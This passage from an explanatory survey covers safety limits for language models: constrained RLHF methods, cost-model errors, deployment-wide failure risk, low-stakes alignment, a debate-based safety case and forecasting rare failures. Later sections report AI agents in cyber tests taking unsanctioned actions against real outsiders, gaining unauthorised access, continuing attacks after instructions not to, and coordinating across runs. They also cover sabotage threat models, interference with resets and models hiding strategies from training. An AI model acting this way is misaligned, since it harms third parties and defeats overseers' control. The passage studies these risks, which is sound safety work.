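Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful at the start and 2.45% after the third round, and the final model was also more helpful. The group also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight.

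A model trained under a limit on average cost can therefore have a low failure probability. But the limit did not require a rate as low as 2.45%, and similar limits have allowed much higher rates.

### How safe responses offset harmful ones

When a limit applies to average cost, safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with responses that have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though the second response is harmful. With these two costs, up to two thirds of the responses could be harmful before the average rose above zero.

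This cannot happen in Safety-Gymnasium, where a safe step costs 0 and never cancels an unsafe one. The bound from Boole's inequality also requires costs that are never negative. A weaker bound holds if the cost model has a lowest possible score, −m. When the average cost is at most −b, the share of harmful responses is at most 1 − b/m. If the lowest score is −10, a budget of zero guarantees nothing, and guaranteeing at most 10% harmful responses requires an average cost of −9 or lower.

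Peng, Guo and colleagues measured both quantities for several training methods, including SACPO and their own method, RePO. SACPO, like Safe RLHF, limits average harm, but trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| Starting model and training | Average cost | Responses with a cost of at most 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
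| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B, no safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. Another experiment started with a model that gave unsafe responses nearly half the time. Its average cost already met the limit, so further training under that limit did not make it safer.

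RePO (rectified policy optimization) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The average can then be zero only if every response is safe. The algorithm sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The penalty weight rises as long as any unsafe responses remain, up to a fixed maximum.

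RePO improved safety without reducing measured helpfulness. Its average reward rose by 1.01 for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20. But RePO did not reach its goal of making every response safe, and while some responses remain unsafe, its penalty still behaves like an accumulated cost. A 1% chance of a response with a cost of 10 adds the same penalty as a 10% chance of a response with a cost of 1.

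### Confidence in the average

A trained model can stay within a limit on average cost for the prompts it trained on but exceed it for others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that tests the model before release.

The algorithm sets some of the prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. To make the candidate likely to pass the test, it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

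average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the budget, and K is larger when the designer wants more confidence. The candidate then responds to the m prompts that the algorithm set aside, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on its true average cost:

U = average cost + t × s/√m

The standard deviation of the m costs is s, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer may keep the original model.

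Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns an "unsafe solution" with a probability of at most δ. An unsafe solution here is a model whose average cost is above τ, so the theorem bounds the first of these probabilities and places no limit on the second:

P(training returns a model with E[C] > τ) ≤ δ

P(a response from that model has C > 0)

The first probability is over the data that the algorithm happens to receive, and the second, the failure probability, is over prompts and responses after training. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* is likewise about confidence in an average. A limit on the failure probability would be a chance constraint, the subject of *Beyond Average Safety* (2026).

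Suppose that 20% of a model's responses have a cost of 5 and the other 80% have a cost of −10, so the average cost is −7. In a test with 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, U would be about −6.9, and the model would easily pass with a budget of zero even though 20% of its responses are harmful. A larger test would make the designer more certain about the average but wouldn't change the share of harmful responses.

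The theorem assumes that the test responses are independent and that their average cost is approximately normal, which is reasonable for a large test. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. The researchers acknowledge that this may fail, for example if users learn to rephrase harmful requests.

The method was tested on three small open models. In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, a budget of zero and δ = 0.1, every returned model had an average cost within the budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so this is fair evidence for the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the budget.

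One experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five budgets, in one trial each. Both methods met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties.

The cost model scored between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful for these two models and the third, Qwen2.5-3B. These figures estimate the failure probability, but they depend on where the cost model places zero. Unlike Dai and colleagues, this group trained the cost model on rankings alone. A ranking depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. The training therefore does not tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

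### A safety budget for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the cost of each response instead of the average cost. Its method, InferenceGuard, controls which tokens the language model produces without changing the model's parameters. Like Sauté RL, InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget to the state, and it subtracts each new token's safety cost from that budget.

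The method assigns an infinite penalty to any response that uses up its budget. If such responses had even a tiny probability, the average penalty would be infinite. The main theorem is therefore that if the best policy has a finite average penalty, it stays within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

The theorem requires that costs never be negative, since otherwise a response could exceed the budget and later return within it. It also requires that some policy can keep every response within budget, and that the algorithm finds the best such policy. A further result shows that the search can use the language model's internal state instead of the text if that state contains everything that determines the costs and the next state.

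In practice, InferenceGuard searches for a good response but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. It generates several possible continuations, each a block of tokens, and keeps those with the highest scores. When it can't measure the cost of an unfinished response, a small neural network called a critic predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes a continuation if the critic predicts that it is more likely than not to exceed the budget. If every continuation looks unsafe, InferenceGuard searches again, avoiding the tokens already tried at each position.

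With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses stayed within the limit when the base model was Alpaca-7B, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. These were the highest rates among the methods tested, but about 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the limit, which an ideal policy meeting the theorem's conditions would never do. The search examines only a limited number of continuations, and the critic can be wrong.

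The experiments also define safety loosely. A response with a total cost of 9 counts as safe, and Ji, Ramesh and colleagues report that the highest costs were just under the budget. They used a cost model from the project of Dai and colleagues, who designed their costs to be negative for harmless text. The first condition therefore holds only if the algorithm removes negative values, for instance by setting them to zero.

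The effect on helpfulness depended on the base model. With Beaver, InferenceGuard achieved the highest reward of any method, because methods with a penalty weight were needlessly conservative on responses that were already safe. The researchers describe the result with Alpaca as a balance between safety and reward. Another method, ARGS, often produced safe answers but achieved very little reward, mostly because its answers were very short.

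The main drawback is the extra computation. For every response, the language model has to generate many continuations that the search then discards. Training the critic also required sampling five responses for each prompt in a training set of 37,400 examples. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues list greater efficiency and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as topics for future work.

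### What newer methods limit

Several newer methods still limit an average. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty weight, which applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget, d:

maximise E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

This penalty resembles RePO's, but it takes the maximum after averaging over responses. For two responses with costs of −10 and 5 and a budget of zero, the average is −2.5, so this penalty is zero. RePO takes the maximum for each response before averaging, so its penalty is 2.5λ. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a limit on the worst response would make training brittle.

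They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is large enough. The required λ grows in proportion to the largest possible reward divided by ε. In their experiments, they chose a moderate λ by trial and error and did not calculate the largest reward, so the theorem does not certify the models they trained.

A different change brings their method closer to a limit on failure probability. Their cost model is a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a harmless response can't have a negative cost. If the outputs were accurate probabilities of harm, the average cost would be the failure probability. Even if they aren't, keeping the average cost within a budget of 0.05 ensures that at most 10% of responses have a cost of 0.5 or more.

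*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that applies a limit on average cost without retraining the language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and LARA selects the one with the highest R − λC. It finds λ in advance by binary search on a small set of prompts, which works because, as with the controller of Schmid and colleagues, a higher λ never raises the average cost of the optimal policy. In tests, the chosen λ met the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

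*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, because an average can hide rare but severe harm. Ideally, the new model produces responses above any given cost no more often than the reference model does, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Under this condition, the failure probability can't rise, but if the reference model fails half the time, the new one may too.

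Dominance is difficult to enforce, so their method, RAD, uses a substitute:

∫ max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ, with u running from 0 to 1

As in the definition of CVaR, q(u) is the cost that a share u of responses does not exceed. The formula adds up the improvements and ignores every u where the new model is worse. Suppose the new model lowers the cost of the safest 90% of responses by 2 and raises the cost of the worst 10% by 20. The average cost rises by 0.2, but the formula gives an improvement of 1.8. The paper notes that this measure alone is not enough to show that the new model dominates the reference.

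Designers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the high-cost end of the distribution. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, improvements elsewhere no longer count, and the measure is closely related to CVaR. The paper suggests that a medical service might choose such weights, while a general assistant could be more permissive. In the experiments, RAD's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. They were also less harmful on HarmBench, a set of test prompts from outside the training data.

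### Errors in the cost model

Every guarantee in this section applies to harm as a learned cost model scores it. Dai and colleagues' cost model, when trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 70.44% of pairs by harmfulness. The crowdworkers themselves agreed with one another on only 66.53% of such rankings.

Pandit and colleagues argue that some of the errors come from training on rankings. If two responses are both harmless, the ranking still pushes the cost of one above the other's, possibly into the unsafe range. The safety labels should prevent this, but k responses to a prompt provide only k labels and k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses provide five labels and ten comparisons.

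They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it scored a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. To measure the problem, they used both cost models to score 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. Human experts then checked the responses that each model had marked safe.

| Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
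|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older cost model marked most of the safe responses as unsafe. Training against such a model could teach a language model to avoid certain words rather than harm. The newer cost model correctly marked far more of them as safe, but about 9% of the responses that each model marked as safe were harmful. If that rate held more widely, a method that kept every response within the cost limit could still produce harmful responses about 9% of the time.

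The test prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' collection, which includes many harmless requests with alarming words, so the test may exaggerate the older model's weakness. But the difference was also large on XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts that tests whether a system can tell harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar. On Safe RLHF's responses, the newer cost model scored 0.91 and the older one 0.07, compared with 0.89 for the human verdict.

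Training can make these errors more common, because it rewards any response with a low cost, including one that the cost model has misjudged. Peng, Guo and colleagues scaled their reward and cost terms carefully, partly to stop models from producing meaningless text that scores well. They used the same cost model for training and for the safety figures in their comparison. GPT-4, rating mostly different prompts, also found RePO the safest method, but it reversed the order of SACPO and Safe RLHF on Alpaca, rating 59.50% of SACPO's responses safe and 51.16% of Safe RLHF's.

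Replacing the cost model with a general-purpose judge introduces other errors. When GPT-4o-mini rated LARA's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, changing λ barely changed either rating. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models, so GPT-4o-mini may have been rating overall quality rather than harm.

Human comparisons can also show a smaller difference between two systems than a cost model does. Pandit and colleagues trained Certifiable Safe RLHF against their cost model. On 120 jailbreak prompts, that cost model classified 14 of Certifiable Safe RLHF's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. When people compared the two systems on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they judged Certifiable Safe RLHF's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455.

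## A language model over a whole deployment

The methods in the previous section treat each response as its own trajectory. A developer can instead treat the whole deployment, from release to retirement, as one trajectory in which every use of the model is a step. The same model is then much more likely to fail at least once per trajectory. Safe RLHF's final model wrote harmful responses to 2.45% of its test prompts. If it answered 100 similar prompts and failures were independent, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 92%.

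### How failure probability grows with use

If each use fails independently with probability p, then n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure probability of the deployment is therefore:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of failures is np. The table applies both formulas to a model that fails, on average, once in a million uses.

| Uses | Expected failures | Failure probability |
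|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The failure rate per use is the same in every row, so a limit on that rate allows either all four deployments or none. A limit of 1% on failure probability allows the deployment with 10,000 uses and rules out the other three.

In the first row the two measures nearly agree, because a deployment of that size rarely contains two failures. In the last row the failure probability is so close to 1 that it would be almost the same for a model that fails ten times as often. The count is therefore more informative for minor failures in a widely used product. The failure probability is useful for failures so serious that the developer hopes never to see one.

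A limit on failure probability must specify a number of uses, or a period for which the developer can predict that number. To keep the probability of any failure over n uses to 1%, the failure probability per use can be at most about 0.01/n, which is one in 100 million for a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If the limit applies to a year and use grows tenfold, the permitted failure probability per use falls to a tenth of what it was, even if the model is unchanged. The developer also has to say what counts as a use, because an agent that works for hours has many more chances to fail than a chatbot has in one reply.

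Rates this low are very hard to verify by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs about 3/p independent tests with no failures. For a rate of one in 100 million, that is about 300 million tests.

### When failures come together

The formula above assumes that failures are independent, but every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden flaw. With the flaw, it fails in one use out of a thousand, and otherwise it never fails. The failure rate is still one in a million on average, and the expected number of failures over a million uses is still 1. But the probability of at least one failure is now 0.1% instead of 63%. If the model does have the flaw, it fails about 1,000 times.

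As with the delivery robot's per-step risks, clustering lowers the failure probability but leaves the expected count unchanged. This makes the deployment safer if the first failure is an irreversible catastrophe, since the other 999 failures add no further harm. If each failure harms a different user, clustering leaves the average harm the same and makes the bad case much worse.

Clustering can also help or hinder testing. A test of 10,000 uses would almost certainly reveal the flaw in this example if the test resembled real use. But it would miss the flaw if the trigger were something that exists only after release, such as a new tool.

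Differences between queries instead raise the failure probability. If exactly one of a million queries always causes a failure and the others never do, the expected number of failures is again 1, but the failure probability is 100%.

The measured rate of a rare failure depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and the fourth in transcripts that scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, from many kinds of testing and training, found no others as severe. This is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan and one per 120 million in the wider search. Neither rate is a good forecast for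 ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in tests the same partner had built, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "low-stakes" to describe situations in which no small number of decisions matters much. People care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that the AI be unable to seize resources quickly or corrupt its own training.

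Christiano compares the actual system with an aligned model, meaning one that acts as its developers intend. The goal is:

total utility with the aligned model − total utility with the actual model ≤ O(ρk√T)

Utility is a numerical measure of how good the outcome is, and the symbols mean the following:

- T is the total number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can change expected utility, if an aligned model makes all the later decisions.
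- k is the latency, so a model that has trained on everything up to decision t is ready in time for decision t + k.
- O(…) means "at most some constant times".

The left-hand side is a form of regret relative to the aligned model. Suppose we start with the aligned model making all T decisions, then replace it with the actual model one decision at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement lowers expected utility by at most ρ, so the total loss can't exceed ρT. Christiano's goal is stricter for long deployments, because √T grows more slowly than T.

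Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, the latency is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the permitted loss is 100 × 1,000 = $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. For fewer than 10,000 decisions, the permitted loss is more than $1 per decision, which is already the most that can be lost.

The system is supposed to reach this goal by continuing to train during deployment. When users start asking for something new, the model may make poor decisions for a while, but those decisions become training data and the next version does better. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form for convex problems, a simple class in which training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano expects neural networks, which aren't convex, to behave similarly, but he does not prove it. The argument also assumes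 that the developer can measure the utility of each decision, although some consequences take years to appear.

Christiano's goal limits accumulated cost, with a budget that grows as √T, but places no limit on failure probability. A system that is certain to make a mistake on its first day could still easily meet the goal.

The argument therefore fails if one decision can be catastrophic. If a single decision can destroy everything of value at stake, V, then ρ equals V, and the permitted loss ρk√T is at least V from the first decision. The bound is still correct, but it permits the catastrophe. Retraining doesn't help, because it can correct a mistake only after the mistake has happened. The average error rate wouldn't reveal the danger either, since one catastrophe in 100 million decisions barely changes it.

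Christiano argues that gradual harm from AI can be disastrous even when stakes are low. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, their situation could deteriorate step by step, without any single decision that matters much.

Retraining prevents this only if the training signal penalises each small harm. A harm that the signal does not penalise can recur at every decision, in which case the total loss grows in proportion to T and the average loss per decision does not fall. Low stakes remove the need to anticipate every new situation, but not the need to find a good training signal.

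### A safety case built on low stakes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has worked on that remaining problem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as reporting false results.

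The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The company sends it a question, lets it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receives something like a research paper, and then resets the datacentre. Two AI systems train by debating whether answers are correct. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other assigns probabilities to them, and a simulated human judge decides the result. This design is meant to make answering honestly the winning strategy, even when a human could not check the whole argument.

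The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such an outcome. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. They then ask whether the agent could make Z errors before the reset.

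Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, each with an independent 1% chance of error. It makes ten errors on average. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions, the chance of reaching 50 in a run is far below one in a billion. If one bad action is enough, the chance is above 99.99%. Whether the same error rate is negligible or disastrous therefore depends on Z.

A malicious agent would cluster its errors instead of making them independently. With an average error rate of 1%, it could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take only bad actions in the hundredth. The safety case therefore needs the limit on errors to hold within each run. Retraining has to interrupt a burst of errors before it reaches Z, so k matters as well as ε.

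Errors could also add up across runs. At ten errors per run, five runs would reach 50. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Because copies of the same system reason alike, they might coordinate without communicating. The debates might also miss a series of statements that are misleading but not false.

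For a version of the argument without a sharp threshold, Buhl and colleagues suggest the bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is Christiano's, and the second accounts for an imperfect training signal. With the earlier figures of $1 and 100 decisions, and an ε′ of 1%, the first term is $100,000 over a million decisions and the second is $10,000. At 100 million decisions both are $1 million, and beyond that the second is larger. However long the deployment lasts, the bound never falls below 1 cent per decision, which represents the gradual harm that Christiano warned about.

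Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One large gap is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings, so the last two claims would fail for those systems. They hope early systems could do alignment research under low-stakes conditions to help prepare for later systems. For high-stakes use, they suggest training on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. This would catch some errors in time, but every action would still need to be safe.

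*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that researchers rarely treat alignment safety cases as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch includes training during deployment. But that training may also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to succeed at sabotage. The developer would have to keep re-estimating Z, because a value that was safe at release might not be safe a year later.

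### Forecasting the worst query

A developer who can't run 300 million tests may still be able to extrapolate from fewer. An ordinary test records only whether a response was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a refusal may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, which gives the developer some warning before any failure occurs.

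If the model answers n queries once each, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the failure probability is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They also forecast the worst-query risk, the largest of the n elicitation probabilities. The worst-query risk matters if users can repeat a query. If the worst query works 2% of the time, a user who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

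Larger deployments include more extreme queries, so the worst-query risk rises with n. To forecast how fast, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment. In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

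Suppose the worst-query risk on the line is 0.01% for 100 queries and 0.1% for 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If the pattern continues, −log p will be 5.18 for 10,000 queries and 3.89 for 100,000, which correspond to risks of about 0.6% and 2%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would produce a specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The comparison method assumed the scores were normally distributed.

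| Worst-query forecasts | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Most forecasts were closer than this, with 72% within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large ratios were small absolute differences. Larger evaluations made the forecasts more accurate. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

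They forecast aggregate risk, the failure probability of the whole deployment, for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the normal distribution. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. A developer who fixed only the worst queries could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

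Two further experiments tested more realistic behaviour. In one, the researchers sampled many full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information about the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In the other, they gave a model different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-case probability was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points when no instruction in the evaluation had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which is the relevant case for a developer whose tests have found nothing.

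These results support using the method as an early warning, but not using it to certify a limit such as one in 100 million. The researchers could check forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, and a model with billions of queries a day would need a far longer extrapolation. Each line is fitted to only ten data points, so the result depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the sample.

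The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers break this assumption when they adapt to the model's responses or share a prompt that works. Failures would then cluster, and the worst query would become common.

### Runs and actions in AISI's tests

Agents take many actions in a single run, so evaluators have to choose between counting failed runs and counting harmful actions. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The test comprised 122 runs of seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, gives both counts, with 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were runs of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment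 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of failed runs estimates the failure probability, and the number of actions per run estimates the accumulated cost if each action has a cost of 1. Here both measures rank the two models the same way because their failed runs contained a similar number of actions on average, 1.9 and 2.

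The total of 19 depends on where one action ends and the next begins. AISI stresses that the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Counting runs avoids this problem, but it gives that agent the same weight as one that took a single minor action.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Links like this between runs would undermine the debate-based safety case, and they also make the 21% an unreliable estimate of how often an isolated run would fail.

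#### The October study

In AISI's follow-up study of October 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the most serious run from a point just before the attack, using a simulator with no internet access. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include between 0 and 16 clarifications that the target was a real person outside the test. They ran each of ten models 225 times, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification, and scored each run only on whether the agent continued the attack, which included completing a harmful action, attempting one or preparing for one.

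By this measure, 42% of the 2,250 runs continued the attack. Mythos 5 did so in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. If that 12% were the true rate, ten such runs would have a 72% chance of including at least one attack. With only 25 runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

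The replays all began when one agent was already about to attack, so these figures estimate the chance of continuing from that point, not the failure rate in ordinary use. To get the failure probability of a whole run, a developer would also need the chance of reaching that point. The 42% combines ten models and nine levels of information, so changing the mix would change the figure.

A wider experiment started earlier in the process. It placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a history of failed attempts, and recorded how far each run got through five stages towards an attack on an outsider. The table gives the share of runs that reached the last stage. The three models whose names begin with GPT are from OpenAI, and the rest are from Anthropic.

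| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Zero failures in testing don't show that the last two models are safe over a long deployment. Even if Opus 5.5's 300 runs had been independent, its true failure rate could be up to about 1%, which would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 similar runs. The evidence is weaker than that because the 300 runs covered only 100 scenarios, each run three times.

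Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before using all their turns. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often with more time. Its 8% covers a shorter horizon than the other models' figures, so the comparison understates its risk.

Järviniemi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the rates would carry over to real deployments. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked less, also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real ones. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the task's rules. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% may therefore depend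 on obstacles that a real deployment would not contain.

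## Learning to avoid catastrophe by asking for help

Low-stakes alignment lets a system learn from mistakes it makes during deployment, which doesn't work for an agent whose first mistake could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help, such as a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the agent is almost as safe as the mentor over the whole task and asks for help on a smaller share of steps as tasks get longer.

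### Survival as a product

At each step t, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Its payoff, μₜ, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Multiplying the payoffs gives the overall chance of survival even if the steps aren't independent, because each payoff is conditional on the agent having survived the earlier steps. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of surviving two steps is the chance of surviving the first times the chance of surviving the second given that the agent survived the first.

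Suppose one delivery robot in 100 has faulty brakes and crashes on its first day, while the others never crash. The payoff is 0.99 on day 1 and 1 on every later day, so the product is 0.99.

The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect. When the agent asks, it sees the mentor's action for the current input and receives the mentor's payoff for that step. It gets no other feedback, because in practice nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. The agent's regret compares its safety with the mentor's on the same inputs:

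regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

If the mentor would survive with a probability of 99% and the agent with 97%, the regret is 0.02.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose for a similar input is almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′:

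|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The constant L sets how quickly old advice becomes unreliable as the inputs grow further apart.

### Average risk and total risk

The usual goal in learning theory is weaker, requiring only that the average regret per step approach zero. An agent can try everything and still meet this goal, because its early losses affect the average less and less as the task goes on, but the goal is useless if one loss ends the task.

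The table compares two agents whose mentor is perfectly safe. Both agents' risk per step approaches zero as the horizon T grows, but the second agent's falls much faster.

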